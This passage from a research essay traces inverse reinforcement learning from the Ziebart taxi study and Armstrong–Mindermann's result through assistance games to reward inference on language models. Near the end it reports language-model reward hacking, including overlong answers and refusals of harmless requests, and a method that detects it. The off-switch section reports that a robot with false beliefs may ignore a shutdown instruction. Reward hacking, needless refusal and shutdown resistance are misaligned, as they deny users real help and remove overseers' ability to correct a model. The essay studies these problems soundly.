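This does not matter when planning on behalf of one person, because the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate also proved that the softmax model is robust to any error in β. It matters when comparing people, because two cyclists who both pump their tires on 73 percent of mornings may not care equally about them. It also matters if one person's β changes. If a cyclist chooses less carefully when she is tired, an observer who assumes a constant β will conclude that the decisions she makes when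 tired are less important to her.

### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues applied the softmax formula to whole paths instead of single actions. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward), so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Their example has three equally good routes from A to B. At A the traveler chooses between a road that leads straight to B and one that soon splits into two routes. Applying softmax at each fork gives the direct route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, while applying it to whole routes gives each a third.

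The researchers compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The table shows how well each model predicted 7,403 trips that the researchers had held back.

| | Share of route distance predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
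| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route, no reward inferred | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Ratliff's margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each fork | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both models of noisy choice beat the margin method, which suggests that allowing for noise helps with real drivers. The difference between the two is smaller.

Under the path model, if the direct route's reward is 0.5 higher than that of each of the other two, a traveler still sets off in the other direction 55 percent of the time, because the other two routes have a higher combined probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a related problem in random environments. Maximizing the randomness of whole histories favors actions with uncertain outcomes, even risky ones, because the environment's randomness counts too.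 Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes softmax choice at each step will find a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one more often than any other. The agent's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula. This condition is lenient, but the traveler who usually takes the worse direction fails it, and so does anyone who makes the same mistake every time.

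### The alley

Suppose a woman walks home from the station every evening in 12 minutes. An alley would cut the walk to 7 minutes, but she does not know that it goes through. An observer with a map assumes that she makes softmax choices with β = 1 and that each minute of walking lowers her reward by 1. Under these assumptions, if she did not mind the alley, she would take the long route on fewer than 1 evening in 100. After seeing her take the long route on twenty evenings, the observer is practically certain that she dislikes the alley more than five extra minutes of walking.

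Watching her for longer makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Letting the observer estimate β as well does not help, because even a woman who chose by tossing a coin would take the long way twenty evenings in a row only about once in a million times. Dislike is therefore still by far the better explanation.

The observer can fix this by calculating her Q values from the streets she knows instead of from the map. In this model, she takes the only route she is aware of, so the observer correctly learns nothing about whether she likes alleys. Some methods described earlier do this by inferring beliefs together with preferences.

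Russell's 1998 problem includes measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, which can help the observer tell ignorance from dislike. If these show that the woman has never passed the far end of the alley or looked at a map, ignorance is a good explanation. If she walks past a sign to her own street every evening, dislike becomes more likely. Ramachandran and Amir repeat this part of the definition, but like Ng and Russell they leave sensory inputs out of their method.

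A record of what a person has seen and heard shows what she could have known, which may differ from what she believes when she chooses. In a 2017 essay, the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting login passwords and resetting them. Because this person has seen every password, an observer might infer that the person wants to reset them. Steinhardt and Evans also consider someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

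### Nine days to write a paper

Repeated errors can come from false beliefs or from the way people weigh the future. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational agent with a constant discount factor would do it on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing.

Hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that, can explain Alice's behavior. Suppose writing the paper gives her a reward of −1 that day and 2.5 the day after, and she divides any reward d days away by 1 + d. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25, to her. Writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so she puts it off. The next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the last day her only options are 0.25 and nothing, so she writes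 the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models of Alice. One assumed that she was optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown strength. After six days, this model gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less to her than the effort it took. When she did the work on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model treated the entire sequence as noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about finishing the task.

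Long plans make a person's reward harder to infer, even when the person carries them out perfectly. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a detail of the plan wrong may predict fewer. An observer who picks the model that predicts the most actions could then choose the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

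### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from errors

The model with hyperbolic discounting did better because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, argue that an observer cannot learn both the errors and the reward from behavior without further assumptions.

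They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. They assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly and only has to find which pairs of p and R satisfy p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

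The cyclist, who pumps soft tires and rides on firm ones, illustrates the main cases:

| Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| 3 for riding on a firm tire, 1 for riding on a soft one, 0 for pumping | Choose the action with the highest value |
| The same numbers with minus signs | Choose the action with the lowest value |
| 0 for everything | Pump when soft and ride when firm, whatever the reward |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward |

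All four rows predict the same behavior, but they imply different ways to help her. If the first row is right, a helper should keep her tires firm. If the second is right, she hates cycling and always does the opposite of what would suit her, so a helper should stop her from riding.

Observing an agent in new environments helps narrow down the reward when the agent acts optimally, but it does not help here, because a cyclist who always chooses the lowest value of the reversed reward behaves exactly like the ordinary cyclist in every city and on every bicycle. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the behavior makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

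*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories will always make the same predictions, either will do for predicting, so physicists don't need to choose between them. For someone helping the cyclist, however, the choice between the first two rows matters because it determines what the helper should do.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

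In science, a preference for simple explanations often settles questions that the data leave open. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference does not eliminate the second row of the table, even though that row seems needlessly contrived. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Their argument starts from the fact that every explanation contains the policy, since a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. The third and fourth rows are close to that minimum, because a program that describes the policy needs only a few more lines to produce either of them. The second row is about as simple as the first, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines.

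Even if the two rows are about equally complex, a small difference between them can matter in this last step. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only ten bits would favor one row by about 1,000 to 1. But which row is shorter depends on the programming language, and there is no reason to expect the true explanation of the cyclists' behavior to be shorter in any given language. The argument still holds, though less neatly than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests.

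Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a real person is much longer than the empty ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to define what counts as rational, which people disagree about with one another and sometimes with themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture. If it is true, choosing the simplest explanation would favor the empty ones, and even if it is false, that method still cannot distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

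They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, since a planner that ignores the reward is fast. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last two rows. But an observer could then combine those rows, explaining some of a person's choices by habit and the rest by a reward for doing whatever she does.

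### Evidence from outside behavior

The argument assumes that the observer knows only the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix how other evidence could help. In their example, a poker player, also called Alice, has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she probably will because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she probably will lose because he seems confident. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

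If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to find out her goal. She is playing for money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, but she is trying to lose if it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below one half. This works only if the parts of the code represent what their names suggest. For a human player, the observer would have to work out what the corresponding brain activity represents.

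The 2025 comparison of inferred rewards with dopamine levels in mice was a modest step in this direction. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every reward and assumed that mice choose the worst option, they would have predicted the same behavior but found a correlation of about −0.3 instead of 0.3. The dopamine data can therefore distinguish between two explanations that fit the behavior equally well. This assumes that dopamine rises with reward, which is well supported but does not follow from the behavior of the mice.

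Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, that they mostly know and mostly say so. Rust could ask Harold Zurcher about his bus engines, and Gleave and Toyer note that asking a person to compare outcomes avoids some of the ambiguity of demonstrations, though it takes more mental effort. But answering a question is also behavior, so someone who always acts against his own interests might also misreport them. Even sincere answers can change with the order of the questions.

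This belief is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about rewards or planners that cannot be inferred from observations. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so people must share assumptions of this kind. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance by their own standards is enough to rule out the cyclist who always does what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". It shows that inference without assumptions is impossible, but nobody has to work without them. The practical question is how accurate the assumptions have to be.

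### Biases that reveal more than good planning does

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied reward inference from simulated people with biases, which it created by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Changing the transition model made people optimistic or made them overestimate their control over events, and changing the discount factor made them shortsighted. The paper then compared observers who knew the bias with observers who assumed softmax choice.

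Seven of the eight biases tested in small random environments had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behavior did, provided that the observer knew the bias and had enough data. The exception was a model of loss aversion. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to infer rewards from.

This happened with a simulated driver who had to deal with slower cars ahead. The driver had one of four rewards, each with a different weight on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 percent, the same as a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. The observer then typically gave the true reward a probability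 of 50 percent.

An agent that chooses actions by softmax can reveal more about its reward than a strictly optimal one, because how often it takes each action shows how strongly it prefers that action. Behavior helps the observer when it varies with the reward, but poor planning does not always produce such variation. A driver who ignored speed altogether, for example, would reveal nothing about how speed affects the reward.

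The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume softmax choice for people with other biases, the results were sometimes worse than if it had kept its initial probabilities. In one of their grids, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

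But the model of the bias did not have to be exact. An observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength often still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. The same was true of an observer who knew that a person was shortsighted but modeled this with the wrong formula.

### Small errors with large consequences

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that no standard model is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition model. The result for the discount factor surprised them, because researchers often choose that factor "somewhat arbitrarily" (Skalse and Abate, 2023, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*). Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would at least lead to a reward with similar optimal policies.

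Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that small errors in the assumptions used to infer a reward function can lead to large errors in the result. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. An error in the discount factor or the transition model, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

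Places A and B show how a small error can do this. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.89 gets 1 at B and nothing at A, so she goes to B and stays. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 might infer the following reward:

| | Stay | Move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At A | −10 | −100 |
| At B | 1 | 91 |

This is the true reward plus shaping, with potentials of 100 for A and 0 for B. It fits her behavior perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9, but at her actual discount factor of 0.89 the shaping no longer fully cancels. Staying at A is worth about −90.9 and moving to B about −91.0, and an agent that starts at B does better by moving to A. A machine that uses this reward with her actual discount factor will therefore take her to A and keep her there.

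The observer's estimate of the policy can also be slightly wrong, and Skalse and Abate proved that this can be just as damaging. If softmax choice is correct, someone who pumps a soft tire on 50.1 percent of mornings prefers pumping, and someone who does so on 49.9 percent prefers riding. If this is the only decision in the problem, their rewards are exact opposites, but an observer would need about a million mornings to tell the two people apart with reasonable confidence. The error matters less here than the theorem suggests. With β at 1, the two options differ in reward by only 0.004, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing, but the theorem's measure of distance ignores the size of the rewards and counts the error as the largest possible.

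These theorems and the simulations of Chan and colleagues can both be right, because they concern different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible reward functions, including one that gives a reward of −100 for a step toward a place with a reward of 1. In the random environments of Chan and colleagues, the observer chose among only 64 rewards, none of them so extreme. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, but the limits must not exclude the true reward. Whether an inferred reward can be trusted therefore depends as much on what the observer knows about which rewards are plausible as on the model of human error.

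### Learning how people err

Researchers can study people's errors most directly when the reward is already known, as in the 2025 study of professional tennis servers, who presumably wanted to win. A machine could learn a planner from such cases and use it to infer rewards elsewhere. An early method of this kind, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first attempt, also tried starting from softmax choice and adjusting the planner to fit a person's behavior. According to Chan and colleagues, however, when Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested the idea in 2019, it had very little advantage over assuming softmax choice, a result they blamed on the neural network used in place of exact planning.

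With better networks, researchers would still need to assume that people err in the same way in both settings. A tennis player who misjudges where to serve may have accurate beliefs about her pension. Checking this would require knowing what she wants from her pension, but an experimenter has no direct access to a real person's reward, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason for using simulations.

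## From explaining behavior to setting the aims of AI systems

In 1998 and 2000, the stated reasons for inferring rewards were to understand animals and people, and to let machines learn an expert's skill. Inverse reinforcement learning has since also been proposed as a way for AI systems to learn what people want them to do. Russell seems to have made this connection sometime between early 2014 and early 2015.

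### From a choir rehearsal to three principles

Russell was already asking in the 1990s where AI might lead. *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview with him, mentions a section of his 1994 textbook called "What if we do succeed?" By 1998 he had both this concern and a method for inferring reward functions from behavior, but the surviving accounts of the 1998 paper do not connect the two.

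In early 2014, Stuart Russell discussed the problem of setting a machine's aims with the charity evaluator GiveWell, but the notes still do not mention inverse reinforcement learning. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he found it unclear how anyone could write a utility function that would keep a machine from making unacceptable decisions. Teaching the machine by reinforcement would not solve this, because someone would still have to define when it gets a reward. The only readily available model was child-rearing, which he called far from perfect.

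Russell later told Quanta Magazine that he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris metro in 2014 when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. A few months later, he said, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry and realized that machines could use it to learn what people prefer.

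This is another recollection from years later, but it agrees with the dated documents. In *Of myths and moonshine* (November 2014), Russell urged AI researchers to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, but he didn't name a method. By March 2015 he was telling Quanta Magazine that inverse reinforcement learning was one way a machine could get those values. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote that it "may offer a viable approach" and cited the papers of 1998 and 2000. They also repeated a textbook example of how a written reward can go wrong, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up as much dirt as possible dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again.

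In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Russell conceded that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". He was still hopeful that machines could learn human values, partly because books and films record both actions and people's attitudes to them. A record of thefts alone would show only that some people want other people's money, but prison sentences also show that others disapprove of stealing it. He also suggested that a risk-averse machine that started with very broad guesses about human values would consult people before doing anything serious.

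These ideas became three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior. The Future of Life Institute (2017) posted slides of a talk by Russell that contain nearly the same list, with "values" in place of "preferences". Inverse reinforcement learning applies to the third principle, but by then Russell and his colleagues had concluded that the 1998 method would not be enough.

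### A robot that wants coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, described two flaws in the simple plan of inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot.

The first flaw is that a robot that adopts a person's reward function would pursue the rewards for itself. If it watches someone make coffee every morning and correctly infers that drinking coffee gives her a high reward, it would try to get coffee for itself. This problem does not arise in apprenticeship learning, where the machine takes the demonstrator's place and is supposed to pursue the same goals. But a household robot works alongside the person, so its goal should be for her to have coffee. The remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing her reward, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is. Russell had already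 made this correction in his essay for Edge.

The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently for her own ends, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee this way never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would explain these things and perhaps let the robot make a few bad cups. A robot that assumes efficient behavior cannot interpret such a lesson, because the lesson is an inefficient way to get coffee.

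### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has states, a set of actions for each player, a discount factor and a transition model that depends on both players' actions. The reward also depends on both:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human cares about. The human learns θ at the start. The robot has only a probability for each possible θ, and it updates these probabilities as it watches her. Both players receive the same reward at every step, but the robot never sees the amount. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is part of the reward. Russell now calls such games assistance games.

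Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a problem with a single decision maker who cannot see the whole state. Each hidden state combines an ordinary state with a possible value of θ, so 100 grid cells and 64 possible rewards give 6,400 hidden states. The robot doesn't have to remember everything the human did, because its current probabilities for θ are enough. Problems of this kind are still difficult, and the solution assumes that the players can agree on a strategy beforehand.

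### Making one of each

The paper uses an example to show why a person should sometimes avoid the action that is immediately best for her. A woman needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

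Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

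The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92 paperclips, worth 92θ, while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). A person who acted as an expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The robot in this example uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is an expert, but expert behavior is still not the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that such games exist, and the benefit of teaching can be small. In this example, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, averaged over all values of θ.

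In their experiment the benefit was clearer. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The robot inferred a reward with Ziebart's maximum-entropy method and then had to act alone from a random starting point. The reward was a weighted sum of either three or ten features, each strongest at one point of the grid and weaker farther away. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest score on

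φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty, with weight η, for any gap between the path's feature totals and φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. In the paper's illustration, this demonstrator visited both good areas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random settings of the reward for each number of features. The robot inferred a reward closer to the true one from the teaching demonstrator, and it lost less value when it planned with that reward. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. A robot that assumes random behavior learns nothing from a path, while one that assumes perfect behavior cannot distinguish between the many rewards that make the same path best.

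No real people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot would interpret each path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which people and robots prepared recipes together. Participants succeeded more often with a robot designed to assume they were teaching it than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One woman picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. The advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from how the robot interpreted people's choices.

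Suppose one recipe needs flour and eggs, and another also needs sugar. Someone who wants the second and is trying to make that clear to a robot will pick up the sugar first. If she picks up the flour, a robot that expects to be taught will lean toward the first recipe, while a robot that assumes she is ignoring it will learn nothing. But if she took the flour only because it was closest, the first robot will be misled. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found both effects in theory. Teaching can be much more efficient than methods based on imitation, but when people's actions serve purely as signals, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets them differently from how the person meant them.

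### Why uncertainty matters

In Ramachandran and Amir's analysis, the best course is to plan with the average of the possible rewards. Russell points out in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this is no longer best if the robot may still get more evidence. In an example from Quanta Magazine's account of the "off-switch game", a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. The room may be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with an average of 10, and not booking is worth 0. Going by the average, Robbie should book.

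Robbie can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off. If all values in the range are equally likely, she will approve 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves will be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, so Robbie does better by leaving the decision to her.

The advantage shrinks if Harriet makes mistakes. If she gave the wrong answer at random 31 percent of the time, asking would be worth no more than booking. The advantage also disappears if Robbie is sure that the room is worth more than 0, even if he is wrong. In a summary of *Human Compatible* and related papers, the AI researcher Rohin Shah discusses two similar objections. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a false belief about the reward may ignore an instruction to shut down, which is when people need the switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a robot that has learned all it can has no further reason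 to defer to anyone. Shah replies that the second objection also matters only if the robot's beliefs are wrong, because a robot that had learned people's preferences correctly would act well without supervision. But the studies of biased and mistaken people give reason to expect the robot's beliefs to be wrong.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is mainly a way to analyze the problem. In practice, developers came to rely on people's judgments of machines' behavior. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind argued for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person gives feedback on the machine's behavior, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the machine to get a high score from the reward model.

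The feedback is often a choice between two outcomes. The learner usually models this choice as a softmax over the outcomes' rewards and adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Leike and colleagues gave two shortcomings of inverse reinforcement learning. First, behavior alone does not determine the reward, and this problem becomes unsolvable if the observer can assume nothing about how rational the person is. Second, the method assumes people act directly for their own reward, even when this is an inefficient way to tell a machine what they want. Asking a robot for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while the robot watches.

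They also doubted that the cooperative version solved the second problem. It requires the designer to specify a probability for every possible reward, which may be as hard as specifying the reward. It also assumes that people know their own reward function. If they did, they could tell the machine what it is.

Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because people can often recognize a good result they could not produce. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a machine has done one. A demonstrator has to know which actions lead to success, but a judge can leave finding them to reinforcement learning, so the machine may become better at the task than the person who trained it. Because the judge compares outcomes directly, much like the apartment hunter in Keeney and Raiffa's method, the learner doesn't need a transition model to work out why she chose as she did.

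The two approaches can also be combined. Quanta Magazine describes a method from Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas in which people rank demonstrations from worse to better. The robot looks for what happens more often as the demonstrations improve, and can then outperform the best one.

Both approaches infer a hidden reward from behavior, since choosing between two answers is also behavior. Both therefore need a model of how the reward leads to the behavior, and can go wrong if people make the same mistake repeatedly. If judges tend to think longer answers are more accurate, a reward model that treats their choices as noisy but unbiased will learn to reward length. Comparisons avoid the second shortcoming that Leike and colleagues named, but only part of the first.

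### Training language models from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means learning from comparisons, became a standard way to train language models. These models still learn from demonstrations first, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. This is behavioral cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

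In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind looked for a better way to use the same demonstrations. Next-token training scores each token separately, although each choice affects all the later ones, so they instead extracted rewards from the demonstrations and optimized whole sequences. One version of their method amounts to ordinary next-token training plus a term that links the value of the text before a token is added to its value afterward. The transition model, often a source of error elsewhere, is not a problem here because choosing a token simply adds it to the text.

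Their analysis suggests that the extracted rewards could also make the reward functions used in training more robust, by linking the demonstration stage more closely with the comparison stage. By July 2025, this line of work had its own survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons is a large neural network, and it is hard to tell what it rewards. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one way to find out, with the language model taking the place of the observed animal.

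In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct the reward used to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, from the models' outputs. They first trained a reward model to recognize toxic text and used it to make the language models less toxic. They then paired non-toxic outputs of each trained model with toxic outputs of the original. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal features, with weights chosen to give the non-toxic output in each pair the higher score. When fitting the weights, ranking a pair incorrectly counted twice as much as ranking it correctly by the same margin.

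The first test used 500 sentences that each described someone or something with one adjective, half of them toxic. The inferred reward had a precision of 0.75 (75 percent of the sentences it assigned to the target class belonged there) and a recall of 0.90 (it found 90 percent of the sentences in that class). In the larger experiments, it classified text as toxic or not with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%". New models trained on the inferred reward did as well as or better than the earlier ones on toxicity tests.

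These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that the method reconstructed the original reward model. The pairs were already sorted by toxicity, so the method could have learned to recognize toxic text from the sorting alone, even if training had barely changed the language model. The inferred reward was also slightly more accurate than the original. Greater accuracy is useful in a toxicity filter, but a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the original.

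Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a method that does not depend on such sorting. They assumed that training makes an answer y to a prompt x more or less likely according to its reward:

π_trained(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(βR(x,y))

This has the same form as the model of the worms, with the base model, from before the training, in place of their passive dynamics. Solving for the reward gives

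R(x,y) = (1/β) log [ π_trained(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ] + c(x)

If β is 1 and training raises an answer's probability from 2 percent in the base model to 8 percent in the trained model, the reward for that answer is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than for an answer whose probability did not change. The term c(x) can be any number for each prompt, so the formula can be used to compare only answers to the same prompt.

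Beigi and colleagues estimate the reward from samples alone. They mix one answer from the trained model with several from the base model, and train a neural network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. These scores serve as the estimated reward. In every setup they tested, the scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. When they trained new models on the estimated reward, those models' answers won close to half of the comparisons with the original model's answers.

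They then split the reward into separate features and looked for the ones responsible for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people want. The cases they studied included needlessly long answers and refusals of harmless requests. The method flags a feature if it adds an unusually large amount to the reward of answers already known to be hacked. These features identified hacked answers with over 90 percent precision, and the researchers could reduce the hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3 percent of their original level. However, the method needs some known examples of the hacking and access to the base model, which an outside auditor may not have. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behavior, and do not claim to recover the exact one used in training.

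### A language model as Russell's observed agent

A language model supplies the three inputs of the 1998 problem better than any animal does. The observer can record as much behavior as needed, in response to any prompts. The model's sensory input is the prompt, and the observer has an exact copy of it. The environment is also simple, at least for a model that only writes text. The observer also has some grounds for assuming that the behavior serves a reward, since developers trained the model to earn one, whereas nobody trained horses to minimize a known combination of energy and force.

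It is less clear that the model meets the other condition, that the agent "is optimizing" the reward. These studies used the reward to train the model, and the finished model may just have acquired habits that earned a high score during training. Strictly, Beigi and colleagues reconstruct a reward that explains how training changed the model's answers. Their formula would produce such a reward for almost any two language models, even if the second had come from further training on random text. A good fit therefore cannot show that the model pursues the reward, just as a good fit to the mice's moves could not show that the mice pursued one.

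An observer could test this by changing the situation, as proposed for the mice. Suppose a model learned to give long answers because judges preferred them, and a new user says she will read only the first sentence. A model that is pursuing her approval should put everything important in that sentence, while one that has only acquired a habit will probably write at the usual length.
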